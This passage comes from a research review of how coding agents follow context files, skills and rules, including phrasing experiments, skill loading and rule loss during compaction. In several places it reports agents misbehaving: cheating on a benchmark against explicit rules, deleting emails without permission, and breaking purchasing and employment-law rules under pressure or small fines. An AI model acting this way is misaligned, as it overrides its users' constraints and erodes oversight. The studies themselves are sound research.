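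Besides adding project facts to an agent's context, people install skills that contain general advice, such as how to write tests in a certain language. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills, each on ten tasks designed to suit it, with four combinations of agent and model. On average, the code passed 76.6% of checks without a skill and 76.9% with one. Only four skills helped significantly, and two did significant harm. Testing 98 useless skills at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five significant results by chance, so some of these six effects may be due to chance.

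The most helpful skill covers Viper, a configuration library, and raised the average score from 59.6% to 77.3%. The intended solutions used Viper, but in half of the runs without the skill, the agent wrote its own configuration code instead. The skill presumably helped by supplying a choice that the agent wouldn't otherwise have made. One of the harmful skills contained templates that agents followed even when the task instructions explicitly specified something else, such as a different file location.

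*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) concludes, partly from the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, that an agent needs only a small set of current facts that it can't work out from the code. That fits most of the results above, though the conventions in *PRAXIS* suggest the set may be larger than maintainers realise.

### Finding information that is available

An agent that can search may not need to be given the facts in advance, provided it does search. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) tracks how agents look through the software libraries they use. With a minimal prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna never looked at the library in 24% of trials, and in another 24% it only listed the files or checked the version number. More prescriptive prompts made it search much more often before writing code, so wording can indirectly supply context. Agents read the library's source code in 23%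 of trials at the lowest effort setting and 81% at the highest.

Offering documentation as an option doesn't solve this problem, since agents never opened Vercel's documentation skill in 56% of cases.

Searching can also lead to an answer that is too vague to use. In a case from *BeyondSWE*, an agent had to write code that requested data from a weather archive. It found a help page saying that "just a timestamp" was enough, but couldn't tell from the page whether to leave out the weather station or send an empty value for it. The archive's source code would have shown which was correct, but the search engine ranked the more readable help page higher.

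Even when an agent comes across a fact, it may not realise that the fact matters. For example, it can see in the repository that a command exists without learning that the team requires it. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compares agents' behaviour before and after developers revised a skill. In its 80 tasks, each revision added a rule that named a command, setting, file or identifier already present in the repository. Four agents took the required action more often with the new version, by 23 percentage points on average. In 57 of the tasks, the old version hadn't mentioned the item, but agents still saw it in the output of their own commands in 42% to 50% of runs. In cases where Qwen 3.5-27B had already seen it, the written rule still raised use of the item by 19 points.

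Telling an agent about a file can help even if the agent could have found the file itself. In the API project, an agent might open `throttle.py`, see that it limits login attempts, and reasonably decide that the API needs something else. The agent would learn from the line "every limit uses `throttle.py`" that it has to use the file for the API too.

### What the null results leave open

The experiments with ordinary context files used unusually complete task descriptions. Gloaguen and colleagues and Lulla and colleagues both had a model write the descriptions with access to the finished change. For CTXBench, the researchers asked for steps to reproduce bugs and, for new features, exact inputs, outputs and error handling. A developer who types "Add rate limiting to the API" gives none of this detail. A context file might be more useful for such a short request because it could supply some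 of what the developer left out, but these studies didn't test that.

All the tasks in CTXBench and in Khatri's study were also in Python. Models have seen huge amounts of Python code, so they probably already know the language's usual tools and project layouts. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that context files might help more with less common languages. Meta's objection to research on public projects also applies here, but less strongly to CTXBench than to SWE-bench, because CTXBench's projects are obscure. The researchers found no consistent difference between tasks from before and after each model's training cut-off.

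The scoring matters most for anyone who wants an agent to follow a team's design guidelines, because hidden tests check what a program does and most guidelines concern how the team wants it built. An agent that writes a second rate limiter instead of reusing `throttle.py` can still pass every test, so a context file that led it to reuse `throttle.py` would not change the score.

CTXBench removed some traces of local conventions to make its tests fair. In 25 of the 138 tasks, it edited tests that demanded more than the description did. One test had required a program to reject a certain input with the exact message "Can not evaluate a library", and the edited test only requires the program to reject the input. That is the right decision for a benchmark, since agents had no way to know the message. But if a team's context file specified the wording of its error messages, an agent that followed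 it would score no higher than one that made up its own.

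## Does phrasing change whether an agent follows a rule?

Task success doesn't show whether an agent has followed the rules in a context file. To measure the effect of phrasing, researchers have to keep a rule's requirement the same, change its wording, and check whether the agent's code meets the requirement. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) did this with one rule written in four styles.

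### One rule in four styles

The rule told agents to put the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function they added or changed. An agent is very unlikely to write this comment unprompted, so nearly all compliance must come from the rule, and a program can check for it without having to judge the code. In paraphrase, the four versions were:

| Style | The rule |
|---|---|
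| Prescriptive | Put the comment below the first line of each Python function you add or change. |
| Explanatory | The same, because our code-audit system uses the comment to find functions that an agent has touched. |
| Conditional | If you add or change a Python function, put the comment below its first line. |
| Prohibitive | Never add or change a Python function without putting the comment below its first line. |

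Tsuchida and colleagues took 86 tasks from CTXBench and added the rule as the last line of each project's own context file, leaving the rest unchanged. Four combinations of harness and model attempted every task three times with each version, for a total of 4,128 sessions. The table shows how often the agents followed the rule.

| Harness and model | Prescriptive | Explanatory | Conditional | Prohibitive |
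|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen Code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment. The researchers excluded sessions in which the agent touched no Python function. Under this strict standard, an agent with a 95% chance of including the comment in each function, independently of the others, would comply in only 77% of sessions with five functions. Opus 5 may therefore have included the comment in considerably more than 78% of functions.

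With Opus 5, the conditional version did significantly worse than the prescriptive and explanatory ones, while the prohibition's seven-point shortfall could be due to chance. With Sonnet 5, all six differences between the styles were significant, and the best and worst were 54 points apart. The two open-weight models hardly followed the rule. Tsuchida and colleagues ran them only on Qwen Code, so it's unclear whether the models or the harness caused the low scores.

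### Conditions, reasons and prohibitions

Tsuchida and colleagues advise developers to avoid conditional phrasing, which did worse than the prescriptive and explanatory versions in all three combinations where style made a significant difference. They suggest that an agent overlooks a conditional rule more easily because it first has to judge whether its action meets the condition. But the prescriptive version contains the same condition, since it covers only functions that the agent adds or changes. Perhaps opening with "if" makes a rule read more like one that may not apply. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

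Some conditions add nothing, so removing them doesn't change what the rule requires. For example, the API team can change "If you add a limit, use `throttle.py`" to "Use `throttle.py` for every limit". Other rules have real conditions that rephrasing can't remove, such as "if a change alters the database, write a migration". The harness can sometimes test such a condition and load the rule only when it applies, as AgentGuard does, so that the rule itself can be a plain command.

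Adding a reason had no consistent effect. It made no difference with Opus 5, tripled gpt-oss-120b's compliance and cut Sonnet 5's by 22 points, a drop that Tsuchida and colleagues don't explain. The reason is technically context, since it tells the agent that an audit system exists, but the agent has little use for that fact. Reasons are most useful in cases that a rule's author didn't foresee, and there are hardly any such cases for a rule that demands a fixed comment on every function. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether to explain a design guideline that takes judgement to apply.

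Telling a model certain facts about a rule can make it less likely to follow the rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing chatbot. A regulation required the company to buy from environmentally certified vendors, which charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt stated this requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B's from 100% to 48%. Okamoto and colleagues think that naming a small fine turns a prohibition into a price. The result suggests that giving a weak reason to follow a rule can lead to less compliance than giving no reason, though there were only 25 trials per condition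 and the task was buying toner, which is very different from writing code.

The prohibition did poorly with Sonnet 5, which fits other evidence that language models have trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that a model can understand a negative instruction and still fail to follow it.

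However, the prohibition that Tsuchida and colleagues wrote is unusual because it uses two negatives ("never" and "without") to demand an action. Prohibitions in context files more often forbid an action, such as editing generated files, so an agent can comply by doing nothing.

Plain bans seem much easier to follow. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, gave Opus four programming tasks, each with bans on two familiar Python tools, and ran each task nine times. Opus followed seven of the eight bans in every run, including those on the logging module and f-strings, a common way of inserting values into text. It broke the eighth, on the `urllib` library, all nine times. It made its network connections without `urllib`, as instructed, but used part of the library to parse web addresses. Opus apparently had trouble with one habit, or with the breadth of that ban,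 rather than with prohibitions in general.

Tsuchida and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote only one sentence for each style. The sentences also differ in length, and all express the same rather artificial rule. To show that conditional phrasing itself does worse, someone would have to test many conditional sentences against many direct ones, for several rules. The 86 tasks also come from just ten projects, and tasks from the same project share a context file, so the results may be less certain than the significance tests imply.

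Sonnet 5 complied between 17% and 72% of the time with sentences that demanded exactly the same thing. The wording therefore changed whether the agent followed the rule, whichever feature of it was responsible.

### Prohibitions that help with the task

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, seem to contradict this in two ways. They recommend writing prohibitions, and they tell developers not to spend effort on wording because "presence beats phrasing". They collected 679 rule files containing 25,532 rules from GitHub and ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times on bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified.

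For their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues selected 58 borderline tasks, which the agent solved between 30% and 70% of the time without rules. The agent solved 50.0% of these tasks without rules and 63.8% with rules the researchers had curated, a gain of 13.8 points, or eight tasks. Randomly chosen rules produced the same gain, and rules meant for the wrong kind of project raised the score to 58.6%. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that having a rule file makes the model work more carefully, largely regardless of what the rules are.

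It isn't clear that the rule files improved the agent's score at all. Scores vary from run to run because the agent solves some tasks only some of the time, and the 50.0% baseline came from a single run of each task. In a second experiment, which averaged three runs, the agent solved 60.3% of tasks with no rules, close to the 59.6% average for the seven rule files in the main experiment.

None of the seven rule files differed significantly from the baseline when tested alone. Zhang and colleagues rely instead on all seven beating it, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent. But the comparisons all used the same baseline, so one unlucky set of baseline runs would have made every rule file look helpful.

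Other agents don't reliably benefit from rules either. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a rules file lowered Codex's score on hidden tests by a third and changed the scores of three other agents by less than 2.5 points.

The evidence for prohibitions comes from a smaller experiment with 35 tasks and a file of 18 rules. Zhang and colleagues removed one rule at a time and measured how many tasks the agent then solved. If it solved fewer, they counted the rule as helpful. Seven rules changed the score by more than five points:

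| Rule, in paraphrase | Effect of including it |
|---|---|
| Don't refactor unrelated code | +20.0 points |
| Don't install new dependencies | +8.6 points |
| Don't modify unrelated files | +5.7 points |
| Preserve backward compatibility | −8.6 points |
| Handle relevant edge cases | −11.4 points |
| Read the existing tests | −14.3 points |
| Follow the existing code style | −14.3 points |

All three helpful rules are prohibitions, and all four harmful ones tell the agent to do something. This pattern is based on very few tasks, since an effect of 5.7 points is two tasks out of 35. Only the ban on refactoring had a significant effect by itself, and it would not be significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. The pattern also stops being significant if the cut-off is ten points instead of five. The researchers call it suggestive and a reason to repeat the experiment with other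 agents.

In another part of the same study, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent one rule at a time on 17 tasks it usually solved. With only the ban on new dependencies, one of the helpful rules in the other experiment, it failed four tasks, and no other rule led to more failures. It failed two when they reran the tasks without rules, so the extra failures could be noise, but the ban's gain of three tasks in the other experiment could be noise too.

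The division into prohibitions and instructions also depends partly on arbitrary choices of phrasing. "Preserve backward compatibility", one of the four harmful rules, could have been written as "Do not break backward compatibility". It would then have counted as a harmful prohibition, unless the new wording had also changed what the agent did.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Zhang and colleagues varied what the rules demanded and measured whether the agent completed the task, while Tsuchida and colleagues kept the demand the same and measured whether the agent complied. Forbidding something can be useful even if "never" is a poor way to phrase the ban. For example, an agent that leaves unrelated code alone probably breaks fewer tests, and the rule could be written as either "Do not refactor unrelated code" or "Leave unrelated code as it is".

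Zhang and colleagues didn't test such pairs. Their closest comparison was between a ban on refactoring, worth 20 points, and a rule to make minimal, targeted changes, worth 2.9. The two rules overlap, though the second is vaguer, and when the researchers removed it, the ban stayed in the file and could still have much of the same effect. "Presence beats phrasing" also goes beyond what they tested. They swapped whole sets of rules, shuffled their order and left some in their original format, but they didn't rewrite a rule and check whether the agent obeyed it more often.

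The same distinction between content and wording applies to conditional rules. Zhang and colleagues found that rules about tools and process, such as investigating the root cause if tests fail, did better than rules about software architecture (63.8% versus 53.4%). They attribute this to tool and process rules depending on the agent's situation. The difference wasn't significant, and even if it is real, it concerns which advice is useful, not whether wording a rule with "if" helps.

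Task success is also the wrong measure for some of the rules Zhang and colleagues classed as harmful. SWE-bench's tests don't check code style, so an agent that worked to match a project's style could score lower and still produce the code the team wanted. In the API project, the team needs to ban second limiters, so it is sensible to keep that ban but phrase it as "Use `throttle.py` for every limit".

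### Shorthand, capitals and threats

There is much weaker evidence that agents follow a rule more often when it is spelled out at length, put in capitals or marked "IMPORTANT", though many people use these methods to strengthen a rule without changing its grammar.

Tang's main experiment compared rules written in full sentences, in compact prose and in a shorthand of tags. For example, a rule in full sentences might be "Use CSS Modules for all styling. Do not use Tailwind CSS", and its shorthand `[Y]CSS_MODULES [!Y]NO_TW`. Across 247 runs, the models satisfied 97.0% of the rules in full sentences, 96.3% in compact prose and 97.2% in shorthand. The margin of error rules out a difference of more than about three points between the longest and shortest versions.

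Compliance depended more on what a rule asked for than on whether it was written in shorthand. It was 99.8% for ordinary rules and 90.5% for rules that went against what models normally do, and shorthand made no detectable difference to either. Developers could reasonably use shorthand to save tokens, though people on the team also have to read the file.

Tang's result is compatible with the large differences that Tsuchida and colleagues found. All three of Tang's formats state each rule directly, rather than as a condition or a double negative. Tang's rules also mostly concern choices that shape a whole program, such as its language or framework. By contrast, an agent has to remember `# @tracked` every time it touches a function, while working on a bug. Wording may matter more for rules that are easy to forget, but neither study tested this.

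Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, tested capitals on questions about science, general knowledge and short passages. They capitalised the words that contained the answer and measured the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the text when computing its output. The capitalised words received more attention in every ordinary model they tried, and accuracy rose by as much as nine points. Capitalising the entire text didn't reliably improve accuracy, which suggests that capitals work by contrast and would have less effect in a context file where every other line is in capitals.

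Coding agents probably gain less from capitals than this suggests. In the two models that reasoned at length before answering, capitals typically changed accuracy by less than half a point. Both of those models are small, but most current coding agents also reason before they act. The researchers also had to know the answer to decide which words to capitalise, and they measured whether answers were correct, not whether the models followed rules.

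"MUST" and "SHOULD" are a more formal kind of emphasis, borrowed from technical standards that define how strong each word is. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, added them to written business procedures that agents had to follow. In early experiments, the keywords alone made a negligible difference. The researchers then also specified which tool to use at each step, the thresholds for each decision and how to handle unusual cases, and DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 60.8% to 82.6%.

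Nearly all of that improvement probably came from the added content, but its placement also mattered. When Schabert and Peters attached information about the tools to the original procedure as an appendix, the success rate rose by less than a point. The rewritten procedures also raised the share of correct answers that DeepSeek reached without following the procedure, from 0.3% to 5.1%, because the clearer text let it infer answers without using the tools.

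A stronger or weaker verb can affect compliance, but usually because it changes what the rule requires. In the purchasing experiment, compliance by Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed when Okamoto and colleagues replaced "expects" with "recommends". A recommendation is optional, so the models arguably read the sentence correctly. Similarly, a team that writes "prefer `throttle.py`" when it means "always use `throttle.py`" allows exceptions it doesn't want.

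Threats and flattery don't help, at least with older models. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put persuasive messages before programming problems and gave them to five open-weight models, none newer than Llama 4 and Qwen 3. The messages included praise, an appeal to friendship, an offer of credit and an explanation of why the task was important. Two pressured the model by telling it that someone would be watching or reviewing its work and warning of "very negative consequences" if it wasn't good enough.

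On 1,055 self-contained puzzles from LiveCodeBench, both kinds of pressure made correct answers less likely than a neutral request did, and the code triggered more security warnings. These effects were small, and none of the other messages significantly changed correctness. On real bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, no message significantly affected correctness or security, though pressure made the fixes longer. Deaconu and colleagues suggest that models associate coercive language with hastier answers because the two occur together in their training data.

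The models wrote each solution in a single reply without running it, so an agent that tests its code might correct some of the errors that pressure caused. The study also measured code quality, not whether the models followed a rule. Still, a message like "this is critical, you must get it right" adds no information, and nothing in the study suggests that it would improve the result.

### Does wording matter less for stronger models?

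The best evidence that phrasing affects compliance comes from the two Claude models in the four-style experiment. Changing the style moved compliance by up to 14 points with Opus 5 and up to 54 with Sonnet 5, the less capable model. Opus 5 led by six points when the rule was a direct instruction and by 53 when it was a prohibition, so its advantage was mostly in following an awkwardly phrased rule. If each new generation of models improved in the same way, careful phrasing would become less valuable.

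Two models can't establish a trend, though. Using one developer's models in one harness does rule out some explanations, such as differences in how the harness presents the context file. But Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 belong to the same generation, so the comparison isn't between an older model and a newer one. They may differ in training as well as capability. Anthropic's guide describes Sonnet 5 as interpreting instructions literally, which could make it more sensitive to phrasing for reasons unrelated to coding ability. A more informative test would run the same sentences on several successive versions of Opus, and then on successive models from OpenAI or Google.

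Sensitivity to wording also doesn't fall steadily as compliance rises. Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never followed the rule, so it varied by only 1.3 points between styles. Phrasing can make a visible difference only when a model follows a rule some of the time. A strong model might therefore seem unaffected by the wording of an easy rule but vary widely on a harder one.

Research on other kinds of rules shows large differences between models. *HireWatch* (2026) tested 18 models on compliance with US employment law when their instructions included pressure from the employer. A strongly worded instruction to comply with the law cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's violation rate from 36.9% to 1.2%. Several Claude models had violation rates close to zero with or without that instruction. Supplying the full text of the law added little beyond the strong instruction, perhaps because the models had already learned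 the law in training.

General ability may not predict which models are sensitive to wording. In one version of the purchasing experiment, Okamoto and colleagues replaced the command with a neutral statement that a regulation covered purchases over $1,000. Compliance then ranged from 19% for GLM 4.7 Flash to 100% for Qwen 3.5 Flash. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted where a model would fall. (The neutral statement also left out what the regulation required, so this wasn't a pure change of phrasing.)

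A sentence that works well with one agent may do badly with another, which matters to teams whose members use different agents with the same AGENTS.md. The direct instruction seems the safest of the four styles that Tsuchida and colleagues tried, because it had the highest compliance rate with three of the four models and the second highest with gpt-oss-120b.

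## Do agents break rules because they have not read them?

In the four-style experiment, the researchers put the rule in a file that the harness loads automatically, but developers can't always count on a rule being loaded. If an agent on the API project writes a second rate limiter, the line "every limit uses `throttle.py`" may have been in its context window the whole time, or may never have been loaded. If it was never loaded, rewording it would be wasted effort.

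### Four states of a rule

When an agent reaches the point where a rule applies, the rule can be in one of four states:

| State of the rule | Example from the API project |
|---|---|
| Loaded into the context window | The line is in the AGENTS.md file in the project's main folder. |
| In a file the agent could open | The line is in CONTRIBUTING.md, a guide for human contributors. |
| Lost in a summary | The developer typed the line into the chat, and the harness later replaced the chat with a summary that left it out. |
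| Never written down | The team agreed on the rule in a meeting and nobody recorded it. |

Developers can easily mistake the second state for the first. By default, Claude Code ignores AGENTS.md if it finds a CLAUDE.md in the working folder or any folder above it. A private CLAUDE.local.md has the same effect, so a developer who creates one for personal notes stops the team's AGENTS.md from loading in their own sessions. Adding an instruction to CLAUDE.md to read AGENTS.md doesn't reliably solve this because, as Anthropic points out, Claude may not open the file. Adding the import line `@AGENTS.md` to CLAUDE.md makes the harness load the text automatically.

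An agent can also miss a rule because the file containing it is too long. Claude Code loads a subfolder's context file when the agent first works there, but if the file is too long, the model receives only the beginning and a note to read the rest. Claude Code has a command that lists the context files loaded at launch, and a hook that can log every instruction file as it loads. It makes sense to check the list or the log before rewriting a rule that an agent has broken.

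### Files that agents don't open

Many open-source projects now have rules about contributions made with AI. They often keep them where a human contributor would look, such as a contributing guide or a template for pull requests. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether coding agents find and follow these rules. They collected 106 issues from 49 repositories and tested each issue against one of four kinds of rule:

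- *Refuse:* the project doesn't accept AI-generated contributions, so the agent should decline to make one.
- *Disclose:* the contribution must say that AI helped to produce it.
- *Verify:* the contributor must run certain checks before submitting.
- *Hand over:* the agent must leave a particular step, such as opening the pull request, to a human.

Four agents tried to fix each issue and prepare a pull request. Nothing outside the repository told them that a rule existed. In a few tasks, the harness loaded the relevant rule automatically. In the rest, the agents opened the file containing the rule in 12 of 347 runs. They broke the rule in 248 runs, and in 242 of those they had never opened the file.

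The last figure is weak evidence that not reading the rules caused the violations. Agents hardly ever opened the file, so almost any outcome would have occurred mostly in runs where they hadn't. The violation rates are more informative. Agents broke the rule in 6 of the 12 runs in which they opened the file (50%) and in 242 of the 335 in which they didn't (72%). The gap is in the expected direction, but 12 runs are too few to conclude much from, and in some of them the agent may have opened the file only after doing the work.

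Agents can also comply with a rule they haven't read. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of runs without any prompting, apparently because it tests its work by default, while GPT-5.3-Codex ran them in only 4%. To find out how much reading the rule matters, researchers have to show it to the agent and see what changes, which Yang and colleagues also did.

#### Skills that stay closed

Skills raise a milder form of the same problem, since the agent at least sees a description of each one. Agents still often don't open them, as Vercel found with its documentation. Liu, Chen and Zhang (*Lost in Implicit Routing*, 2026) tested this on 82 tasks, each supplied with the skills it called for and up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. Three open-weight models opened 73.6% of the relevant skills when there were no irrelevant ones, but 27.4% when there were 1,000. In about half of the runs with 1,000 irrelevant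 skills, they opened no skill at all.

The models could usually recognise the relevant skills. When Liu and colleagues asked them only to choose skills from the long list, without doing the task, the models picked 73.9% of the relevant ones. GLM-5 picked 82.5% this way but opened only 20.9% while working. In a test on ten tasks, replacing the irrelevant names and descriptions with placeholders of about the same length raised the share of relevant skills opened from 18.6% to 63.9%, so the length of the list wasn't the main problem. Telling the agents to consider skills before starting raised the share to 44.6%.

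Few projects have 1,000 skills. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Roulette*, cite a median of four for moderately popular repositories that have more than one. The result without irrelevant skills is therefore more useful for most teams, and even in that test the agents did not open about a quarter of the relevant skills. As with rules, the chance of missing at least one grows with the number needed. An agent with an independent 60% chance of opening each of four skills would open all four only 13% of the time. Lee and colleagues have planned 20,400 trials to find out what makes agents open a skill.

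Task success rates can hide an agent's failure to open relevant files. On a smaller set of tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 30.9% of the relevant skills instead of 81.3%, but its success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, because it could often work out the information in the skill without opening it. No agent can work out that this team counts requests per customer key, so an unopened file of local rules would probably harm compliance more than an unopened skill harms task success.

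### Rules that disappear from long sessions

When the harness compacts a long session, the model has to write the summary before it knows what the rest of the session will involve. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) calls the summary "a prediction about the session's future needs". A summary can also make a matter seem more settled than it was. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex, Claude Code and several other agents build each summary on the previous one. If one summary omits a rule, later ones will lack it too, unless the user or the harness supplies it again.

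*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often summaries omit the user's rules. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program that they could run but whose source they couldn't see. The prompt set three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the model had been told to keep the user's constraints in its summaries.

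The number of omitted rules varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 of the three rules per summary and never omitted all three. GPT-5.4 omitted an average of 1.8, and GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest of these models, omitted 2.7, with none of the rules in 80% of its summaries. Newer models may write better summaries, but three models from two companies are too few to establish that.

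For a more realistic test, Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary left out 19% of them, or 24.5% when a different model judged the summaries. The type of constraint mattered more than these averages suggest:

| Type of constraint | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
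| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

An agent that forgets what it is building can look at the files it has already written. It can't recover an instruction like "don't touch the login page" from those files if the developer only gave it in the chat. Salle and colleagues suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task and loses constraints like this one, which it needs only to continue correctly. Most design guidelines concern how to work or what to leave alone, so a guideline typed into the chat is especially at risk of being lost. Benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the loss, since task scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely depended on how early the harness compacted the session.

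Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. They inserted constraints into long histories, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. In coding sessions with constraints from real GitHub issues, no method kept more than 28.6%. Small open-weight models wrote most of these summaries, and the researchers built many of the histories by joining separate conversations on similar topics. Both may explain some of the difference from the 81% that survived in Salle and colleagues' real sessions.

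Adding "This is an important constraint:" raised the share of constraints that survived summarising from 24.4% to 38.3% with one set of summarising instructions and from 9.1% to 22.0% with another. Emphasis may therefore be more useful for keeping a rule in a summary than for getting an agent to obey it, but most of the emphasised rules were still lost. Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90% of constraints by instead having a small model copy them from the user's messages into a separate list, which the harness then attached to the summary.

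#### Does losing the rule cause the violation?

An experiment with an email inbox comes closest to answering this question. Wang and colleagues asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without permission in 30 sessions.

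The summary kept the constraint in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent made unauthorised deletions in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the constraint was missing (37%). Restating the constraint after compaction, with the same summaries and inbox, reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. Missing text therefore explains more than half of these violations. In the other 13 sessions, the agent broke a rule it had just received. This was an older model managing email, so the proportions could be quite different for a current coding agent.

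The cheating that Salle and colleagues saw in their own benchmark began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction don't explain it. They suggest that the cheating could instead cause the loss, since a model that is already breaking a rule is unlikely to copy that rule into its notes.

Where a team keeps a rule determines whether it returns after compaction. Claude Code rereads the main context file at that point, but Anthropic says that context files in subfolders and rules tied to file paths are lost in the summary with everything else. They load again when the agent next works on a matching file. If the API team tied its guideline to the folder of routes, this would do little harm while the agent was editing routes, but the guideline could be missing while the agent was planning the change or writing a limiter in another folder. Claude Code does restore skills that the agent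 has opened, but it cuts off the end of long ones and drops the oldest if there are too many. Moving every rule to the main context file would avoid these problems, but it would create the long file that advocates of short instructions warn about.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

An agent can't read a rule that exists only in people's heads, and such rules are hard to count because they leave no text. Gaps in existing context files give a rough idea of how common they are. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 2,300 context files in which 69.9% covered implementation details but only 14.5% mentioned security and 14.5% performance. Some teams probably have no special rules on those subjects, or enforce them with other tools, but it would be surprising if six projects in seven had no local expectations about security that an agent might violate.

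Some written rules have no effect on agents because they are kept where agents can't read them. Yang and colleagues found AI policies on project websites and in separate repositories, out of an agent's reach, and excluded them from their benchmark. Rules on the API team's wiki are also out of reach.

Other rules are only implied or are too vague to act on. Voria and colleagues used a language model to extract 14,902 instructions from 621 versions of context files. Only 69.3% were explicit, meaning the file stated them directly instead of implying them through an example or the surrounding text. Only 58.6% were also actionable, meaning they described something concrete for the agent to do. A maintainer may remember putting a rule in AGENTS.md when the file only contains a code sample that follows it, so the agent has to guess that there is a rule even though the harness has loaded the file.

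### How often do agents follow rules in loaded files?

Voria and colleagues then checked whether agents had followed the explicit rules. They matched 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made in 268 public repositories with the version of the context file in force at the time. Most of the rules were probably in the context window when the agent began work, though the researchers couldn't confirm this for each session.

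The researchers could measure only a minority of the rules. Following or breaking a rule had to leave evidence in the changed files, which excluded rules such as "run the linter". For each remaining rule, a second language model wrote ten candidate scripts and pairs of invented commits, one that followed the rule and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. Finally, an agent had to have changed a file of the type the rule covered. These requirements left 2,053 of the original 14,902 instructions.

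On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. They always followed 54.4% of the rules, never followed 37.3%, and followed the other 8.3% some of the time. The table shows some of the categories.

| Category | Rules measured | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
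| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

When the researchers excluded rules with little evidence, only the gap between implementation and testing remained significant. Architecture is the category closest to a design guideline such as "every limit uses `throttle.py`", so its low score is worrying, but that score comes from just 40 rules and didn't differ significantly from any other category's. Copilot's average compliance was 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. This doesn't show that Copilot is better at following rules, because different projects use different agents and ask different things of them.

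I think the measurements cover too few commits per rule to show that agents completely ignore more than a third of the measurable rules in files they have loaded, as the results suggest at face value. The median rule applied to only three commits, and about a quarter of rules applied to just one, so compliance with those had to be either 0% or 100%. Small samples don't fully explain the results, though, because 86.2% of rules with at least five commits were still always or never followed.

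Faulty scripts are a bigger problem. One of the researchers inspected 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly checked what the rule required. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. For the API project, such a script might require every limit to use the same number of requests as the sample in AGENTS.md. The script would then fail many commits, and the rule would appear in the results as one that agents never follow.

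If the same share of the 2,053 scripts were faulty, that would be about 590 scripts, compared with 766 rules in the "never" group. They can't all have made agents look worse, since many scripts err in the other direction. When run on a commit with nothing relevant in it, 62.3% of the accepted scripts marked the agent as compliant. The scripts also checked whole files instead of only the changed lines, so they could count a violation against an agent when it was already there. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how many of the "always" rules agents would have followed anyway.

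The study makes it unlikely that loading a rule is enough to make agents follow it, even if the true figure is well above 60%. Similarly, *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in their skills in 10.0% of cases, for instance by missing a condition or following a procedure whose assumptions no longer held.

### Which rules does supplying the text repair?

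Yang and colleagues' other experiments show what happens when the agent no longer has to find the rule. They tried three ways of steering the agents:

- *Reminder:* they added one sentence to AGENTS.md saying that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the repository's AI policy.
- *Quotation:* they copied the rule itself into AGENTS.md, word for word.
- *Feedback:* if an agent broke the rule in an unaided run, they told it which clause it had violated and asked it once to fix the submission.

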